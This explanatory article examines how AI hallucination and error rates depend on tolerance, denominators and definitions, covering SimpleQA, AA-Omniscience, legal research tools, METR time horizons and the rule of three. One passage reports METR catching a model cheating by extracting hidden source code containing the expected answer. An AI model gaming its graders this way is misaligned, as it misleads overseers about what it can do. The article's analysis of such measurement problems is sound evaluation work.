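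The paper uses a "rote memorizer" in its proof but does not recommend it. This procedure stores every question with its answer and returns an empty reply to anything new. Suppose questions use only 26 letters and a space, and all but 0.4% of them have at most 20 characters. The paper's formula then requires about 2 × 10³⁴ examples for a 99% chance of an error rate below 1%. The paper also shows that, in the worst case, no other method needs far fewer examples.

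Suzuki and colleagues conclude that the hallucinations that cause trouble in practice come from the data or the algorithm rather than from an unavoidable limit of computation. They are right that the diagonal argument doesn't explain why a chatbot gets a birthday wrong. But their theorem doesn't show that developers can make such errors rare, because it requires more examples than anyone could collect. Real language has patterns that reduce the amount of data a model needs, and Suzuki and colleagues deliberately avoid assuming any.

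### Facts that appear only once

Some facts, such as a person's birthday, can't be worked out from other examples, so a model that has never seen them can only guess. Kalai and colleagues use such facts to derive a lower bound on the error rate of a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but hasn't been further trained as a chatbot. If the model is calibrated, its error rate on these facts is at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. Their bound subtracts small corrections, including one for imperfect calibration.

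The bound uses an idea from Turing, who estimated the chance of encountering something new from the share of things seen only once. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then about 20% of the birthday mentions in new text of the same kind will be for people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A pretrained model imitates that kind of text, so it also states birthdays for such people. A random date is right about once in 365 tries, so about 20% of the birthdays the model states should be wrong.

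A larger tolerance κ would not reduce the error rate much. If dates within 30 days of the true birthday counted as correct, a guess would be right about 17% of the time, and the expected error rate in this example would fall from about 20% to 17%.

Kalai and colleagues argue in OpenAI's preprint that the usual training objectives produce errors even when the training text contains none, and that errors in real text may raise the rate further. The bound is more relevant to chatbots than the diagonal argument because it concerns ordinary facts and gives a rate. But it does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could look up answers in a fixed database, use a calculator for arithmetic and say "I don't know" to everything else. If the database had no errors, the system would never hallucinate, though it could answer only a small share of what people ask.

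### What the limits mean for deployed systems

The paradox produces infinitely many failures only if questions can be any length, but every deployed chatbot has a maximum question length. That leaves finitely many possible questions, and a table listing the correct answer to each one would never be wrong. In the simplified argument above, the trick question also contains the whole program it is meant to defeat, so for a language model with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, it would be far too long to enter.

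Nobody could write such a table, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ sequences of ten words. Short questions can also be very hard, as with the number based on Goldbach's conjecture. A limit on length therefore avoids the theorem but does not provide a reliable system.

How often hard questions come up also matters. In the dosage problem, two rates picked at random would almost never be exactly equal. Ties are common when they happen by design, for example when a hospital sets two machines to the same rate, but choosing either machine would then usually do no harm.

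Another objection is that current chatbots do not reason consistently in the sense the theorem requires. For this reason, Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, accepts the theorem but does not apply it directly to language models. He also does not equate an ordinary confidence cut-off with the "I don't know" function in the proof. Instead, he uses the theorem to support his proposal that benchmarks should record abstentions separately and stop scoring them the same as errors. That proposal doesn't depend on the paradox, because the arithmetic of guessing already supports it.

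*Two Mathematical Perspectives on AI Hallucinations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions whether the paradox applies beyond mathematical or computational problems. The paradox doesn't seem to explain the errors on many everyday questions. A birthday is one of 366 dates, and a model gets it wrong because it lacks the information, not because it can't tell whether two numbers are equal. Rewording the question can change a chatbot's answer, but that doesn't show that the theorem is the cause.

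The paradox paper has been public since August 2024 and still appears to be a preprint. Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal, but that is weak evidence that the proof is correct, since few people may have read its long technical supplement carefully. The basic difficulty is well established in computability theory, and a reader can check it with the dosage example. The stronger claims about detecting errors and explaining answers depend more on the full proof.

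Hansen still considers the result important to the future of AI. In his 2026 abstract, he calls the missing mechanism an "indeterminacy function", which determines when an AI is correct and when it cannot answer with full confidence. He says that no modern chatbot has one, and that without it AI "will always hallucinate" and superintelligence is impossible. This partly answers the objection about artificial questions, because people would expect a superintelligent system to handle any wording, however strange. But "always" can only mean that the system will always fail on some questions. A chatbot that made one mistake in a billion answers would still lack the guarantee, and the theorem does not distinguish it from one that is wrong half the time.

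## How these choices change claims about hallucination and reliability

Someone choosing a chatbot needs to know how often it is wrong. Publishers usually report this as a percentage, which depends on the error tolerance and on what they divide the number of wrong answers by.

### Three rates from the same answers

The hypothetical system from the regrading example abstained on two of ten numeric questions and answered the other eight with errors between 0 and 40%. The table shows three percentages that someone could reasonably call its hallucination rate.

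| Relative tolerance | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of answers given | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 87.5% | 78% |
| 1% | 50% | 62.5% | 71% |
| 5% | 30% | 37.5% | 60% |
| 10% | 20% | 25% | 50% |

The same ten responses can give a hallucination rate anywhere from 20% to 87.5%, depending on the error tolerance and the denominator. Widening the tolerance from 0 to 10% cuts wrong answers as a share of all questions by more than two-thirds, but as a share of questions not answered correctly by only about a third. The second share falls less because an answer reclassified from wrong to correct leaves both its numerator and its denominator.

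A company that sends every customer question to the system may want false answers as a share of all questions, because that shows how many to expect. A customer reading an answer needs false answers as a share of answers given. The last column shows how often the system gives a wrong answer instead of responding "I don't know" when it doesn't have the right answer.

That last rate can rise when a system improves. Suppose that, at a tolerance of 10%, the system learns the correct answers to the two questions it used to decline. It still answers two questions wrong, so the share of all questions it gets wrong stays at 20%, and the share of its answers that are wrong falls from 25% to 20%. But those two questions are now the only ones it doesn't get right, so the last rate doubles from 50% to 100%.

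The last rate also has the advantage that easy questions don't affect it. If a developer added 90 questions that the system always gets right, the other two rates would fall to about 2%, while this one would stay at 50%.

### GPT-5-mini against o4-mini

The table adds the third rate to the SimpleQA results given earlier for OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini.

| Measure | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
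|---|---|---|
| Correct, of all questions (accuracy) | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, of answers given | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

The older o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but does worse on all three error rates. It gave two more correct answers per 100 questions but also 49 more wrong ones, so a penalty of just over 0.04 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking. Kalai and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini also becomes more accurate than o4-mini when the questions state how answers will be scored. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy on the ordinary test therefore seems to come from guessing less often rather than from having less knowledge.

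Developers don't all report the same measure. OpenAI's page lists correct answers, errors and abstentions separately, using figures from the GPT-5 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks). Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the net score (correct answers minus wrong ones). Kalai and colleagues cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example of using accuracy as the headline figure for SimpleQA, which the test's creators did not intend.

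The net score is −4 for OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini and −51 for its o4-mini. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, therefore looks far better by net score, but slightly worse by accuracy alone. Listing the shares of correct answers, errors and abstentions is the most useful format because readers can calculate the other measures from them. These documents date from 2025 and early 2026, so each company may have changed its measures since.

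### The hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience

A widely used leaderboard reports the least intuitive of the three rates. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 difficult factual questions in areas such as law, health and software. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The models have no search tools, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model then sorts each response into one of four groups, and the hallucination rate is

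wrong / (wrong + partially correct + abstained)

Correct answers don't appear in this formula, so it is the share of questions not answered correctly, with one extra category.

The "partially correct" grade works as a second, looser tolerance. If the reference answer is 24.8, "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but not detailed enough, while "28.0" is wrong. A partially correct answer doesn't count towards accuracy or as a hallucination. The grading instructions are not fully consistent about where this category begins. Under them, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference is "100 million", but "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the reference is 28, because it gives more detail than necessary.

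When the benchmark launched, GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% and gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions. The rate excludes questions the model answered correctly. GPT-5 answered 39% correctly, so the 81% applies only to the other 61%. The rate is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are false.

Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, had a hallucination rate of just 26% because it declined most of the questions it couldn't answer. It answered 16% of the questions correctly and, given that hallucination rate, about 22% incorrectly. Leaving aside partially correct answers, about 58% of Haiku's answers were wrong, compared with about 56% of GPT-5's. A user who received an answer from either model had roughly the same reason to doubt it, although GPT-5's hallucination rate was three times Haiku's.

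In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed MiniCPM5-1B with the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, 1%. The "1B" in its name indicates about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A 1% rate means the model abstained or gave a partially correct answer on 99% of the questions it didn't get right. That is honest behaviour, but the rate doesn't show whether the model could answer any questions correctly.

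Jackson and colleagues rank models by net score, on a scale from −100 to 100. At launch, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. A model that always abstained would score 0, which would have placed it fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that a later version could halve the penalty for wrong answers.

Scores have risen a lot since then. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version that removed questions that had become too easy, a different model leads on each measure. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score (54), Claude Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy (68%) and Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate (4%). The next table estimates the full results for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 from their published figures, assuming the net score is still calculated as it was at launch.

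| Measure | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | about 5% | about 22% |
| Abstained or partially correct | about 37% | about 10% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it guesses much more often when it doesn't have the answer. About three-quarters of its answers are correct, though readers could take its 69% hallucination rate to mean that most of what it says is false. People who can easily check each answer might prefer it for its higher accuracy, but Gemini 4 Carbon is probably better for those who can't.

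The choice of measure also affects general rankings. According to Raschka, who writes about machine learning, the latest version of Artificial Analysis's overall index of model ability gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to the "non-hallucination rate". If that rate is 100% minus the hallucination rate, a model that always abstains would get 5 of the 15 available points, more than the 4 points for a model that answers every question and gets 40% right. Gemini 4 Carbon would get about 10.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 about 8.4.

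### The dispute over legal research tools

Changing the definition of an error changes how many answers are counted as wrong, which changing the denominator does not. In 2023 and 2024, two legal publishers, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, began selling AI tools that search legal documents before answering. A Thomson Reuters executive said this approach "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero", and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

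Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* with 202 legal questions, which they registered publicly before the test. They checked the replies by hand and counted a reply as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support what it said. They call replies with the second problem "misgrounded". For example, a reply that says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is accurate if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established this. The same reply is a hallucination if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, and incomplete if it cites nothing.

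By this definition, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on just over 17% of the questions. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, another Thomson Reuters product, did so on about a third.

The companies used "hallucination" differently. One Thomson Reuters executive appeared to mean only invented cases, statutes or regulations, while another meant plausible replies that are completely false. LexisNexis's promise was true in the narrow sense that its links led to real documents. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it cited a real case decided by a different judge. Magesh and colleagues object that, by this standard, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would be free of hallucinations.

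A hallucination rate can change a lot depending on which errors count. Suppose 9 of 100 replies make false statements, one of them by inventing a case, and another 8 are misgrounded, meaning they are true but cite the wrong source. The rate is 17% if both kinds of error count, 9% if only false statements count and 1% if only invented cases count. The real tools' headline rates combine false and misgrounded replies, so they can't be compared with a claim about invented cases.

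The broad definition suits legal research because lawyers have to support their arguments with sources. Magesh and colleagues argue that a real but irrelevant citation can be more dangerous than an invented one, because a lawyer has to read the source to find the problem. They concede that support is a matter of degree and that an overruled case may still give a lawyer a useful place to start, but they counted such citations as misgrounded.

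A reply can describe the law correctly and still cite a source that doesn't support it, as the researchers explain in a passage reproduced by infoDOCKET (2024), a news site for librarians. A summary by Stanford HAI, the university institute involved in the work, says that the tools "produced incorrect information" more than 17% of the time, which a reader could easily take to mean that they misstated the law in all of those cases.

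The hallucination rate also depends on whether incomplete replies are included in the total. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete replies to 62% of the questions, compared with 18% for Lexis+ AI and 25% for Westlaw's tool. Without these replies, the hallucination rate rises to about 21% for Lexis+ AI and to nearly half for each of the other two. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI look equally reliable over all questions, but a complete reply from Ask Practical Law AI was more than twice as likely to contain a hallucination as one from Lexis+ AI.

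Westlaw's tool is also at a disadvantage because its replies are longer. They averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a single error anywhere makes the whole reply count as a hallucination. If Lexis+ AI kept its error rate per word but wrote replies as long as Westlaw's, its hallucination rate would rise from about 21% to about 31%. Length could therefore explain some, but not all, of the gap between the two tools.

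The researchers also tested GPT-4 without access to legal documents, and it hallucinated more than the legal tools. Its instructions were not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have discouraged it from abstaining and widened the gap.

None of these figures estimates how often lawyers see hallucinations in everyday use. Magesh and colleagues chose hard questions, including some based on false premises, to test whether searching documents had solved the problem. They say their rate is not meant to represent all legal queries. The products have also changed since the tests in spring 2024, so LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the results with caution. The results are still good evidence that "hallucination-free" was an overstatement in 2024.

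### Time horizons and the permitted error rate

Claims about how much work an AI system can do depend on the permitted error rate, δ. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, measures the length of tasks that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) can complete. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%. In the terms used here, δ is 50% for the first and 20% for the second.

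A horizon can shrink sharply as the error tolerance δ falls. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 5 hours and an 80% horizon of 50 minutes. If its success rate follows a logistic curve on a logarithmic time scale, its horizon is about 18 minutes at 90% success and about 47 seconds at 99%. The same agent could then be described as able to do five-hour tasks or 47-second tasks, depending on the required success rate. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

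The permitted error rate, δ, matters less for claims about progress. METR finds that the 50% and 80% time horizons have grown in very similar ways, so either shows how fast agents are improving. But anyone handing a task to an agent has to choose a δ that fits how serious a failure would be.

A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time on average, but its success rate on individual tasks of that length can be much higher or lower. GPT-5's 50% horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only with the last group. A user whose work resembles the tasks it always fails would find it useless, regardless of its average success rate.

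The definition of success matters as much as the required rate of success. METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
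| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | more than 270 hours | not given |

All three estimates come from the same runs, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. Its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and the interval for even the lowest estimate extends well beyond that.

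Excluding the runs where the model cheated removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. It also assumes that the remaining runs are typical. If the model mostly cheats when it can't solve a task honestly, excluding those runs will make it look more capable than it is. Counting them as failures can make it look less capable than it is, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if cheating had been impossible. Counting them as successes measures how often the model gets past the grader, which is not what someone assigning it real work wants to know.

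METR also reports that agents do substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. A program can pass every automatic test and still not be good enough to use.

### How much evidence a low error rate needs

Rare errors take many trials to find, and METR's difficulty with a 99% horizon is one example. If a system errs independently with probability p on each answer, its chance of making no errors in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that is wrong 1% of the time has a 37% chance of answering 100 questions without an error, so a perfect score on 100 questions is weak evidence that a system's error rate is below 1%.

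The usual standard is 95% confidence. This means ruling out any error rate that would have produced a perfect score less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 answers with no errors, the true rate is probably below 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table gives the exact number of answers needed, and shows that even a single error raises it considerably.

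| Claimed error rate | Answers needed with no errors | Answers needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

No number of correct answers can show that a tool's error rate is zero. If a legal tool had made no errors on all 202 questions that Magesh and colleagues asked, its true error rate on such questions could still have been as high as 1.5%.

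The count should include only questions the system answers, so a system that answers one question in ten needs about 3,000 questions to produce 300 answers. The answers also have to be independent. Asking thirty questions in ten wordings each gives 300 answers, but a system that doesn't know a fact will probably get it wrong in most of the wordings. The evidence is then closer to 30 answers than to 300, and a perfect score would support only a claim that the error rate is below 10%.

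Grading errors also limit what a score can show. An estimated 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, so a system that was always right could appear to be wrong about 3% of the time. A score on that test therefore can't confirm an error rate below 1% unless someone checks the apparent errors by hand. Human graders also disagree with each other. When a fourth person regraded 48 of the legal replies, the two gradings matched 85% of the time. That is respectable for such difficult material, but a difference of a few percentage points between tools could come from disagreement between graders.

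Like the guarantees based on held-out questions, the rule of three covers only questions similar to those in the test.

### What a claim has to state

The opening example's claim that the building-height tool is "95% accurate" can't be checked because it leaves almost everything unspecified. The table gives a version that can be checked, using invented results.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
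| Questions | 1,200 questions about building heights, drawn at random from those customers asked last month |
| Tolerance | an answer is correct if it is within 5% of the surveyed height |
| Treatment of abstentions | counted separately, neither correct nor wrong |
| Coverage | 75% (900 questions answered, 300 declined) |
| Denominator | the 900 answers given |
| Permitted error rate | 5% |
| Sample size and result | 27 of 900 answers wrong, or 3% |

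With 27 errors in 900 answers, the true error rate is probably below about 4%, which supports the claim that it is below 5%. Readers can also calculate from the same counts that wrong answers make up 2.25% of all questions and about 8% of the questions the tool didn't answer correctly.

A reader can also apply a different penalty to these totals, but applying a different tolerance requires the individual answers and the surveyed heights. For example, an architect who needs heights to within 1% can't tell from the totals how many of the 873 correct answers would still count as correct.
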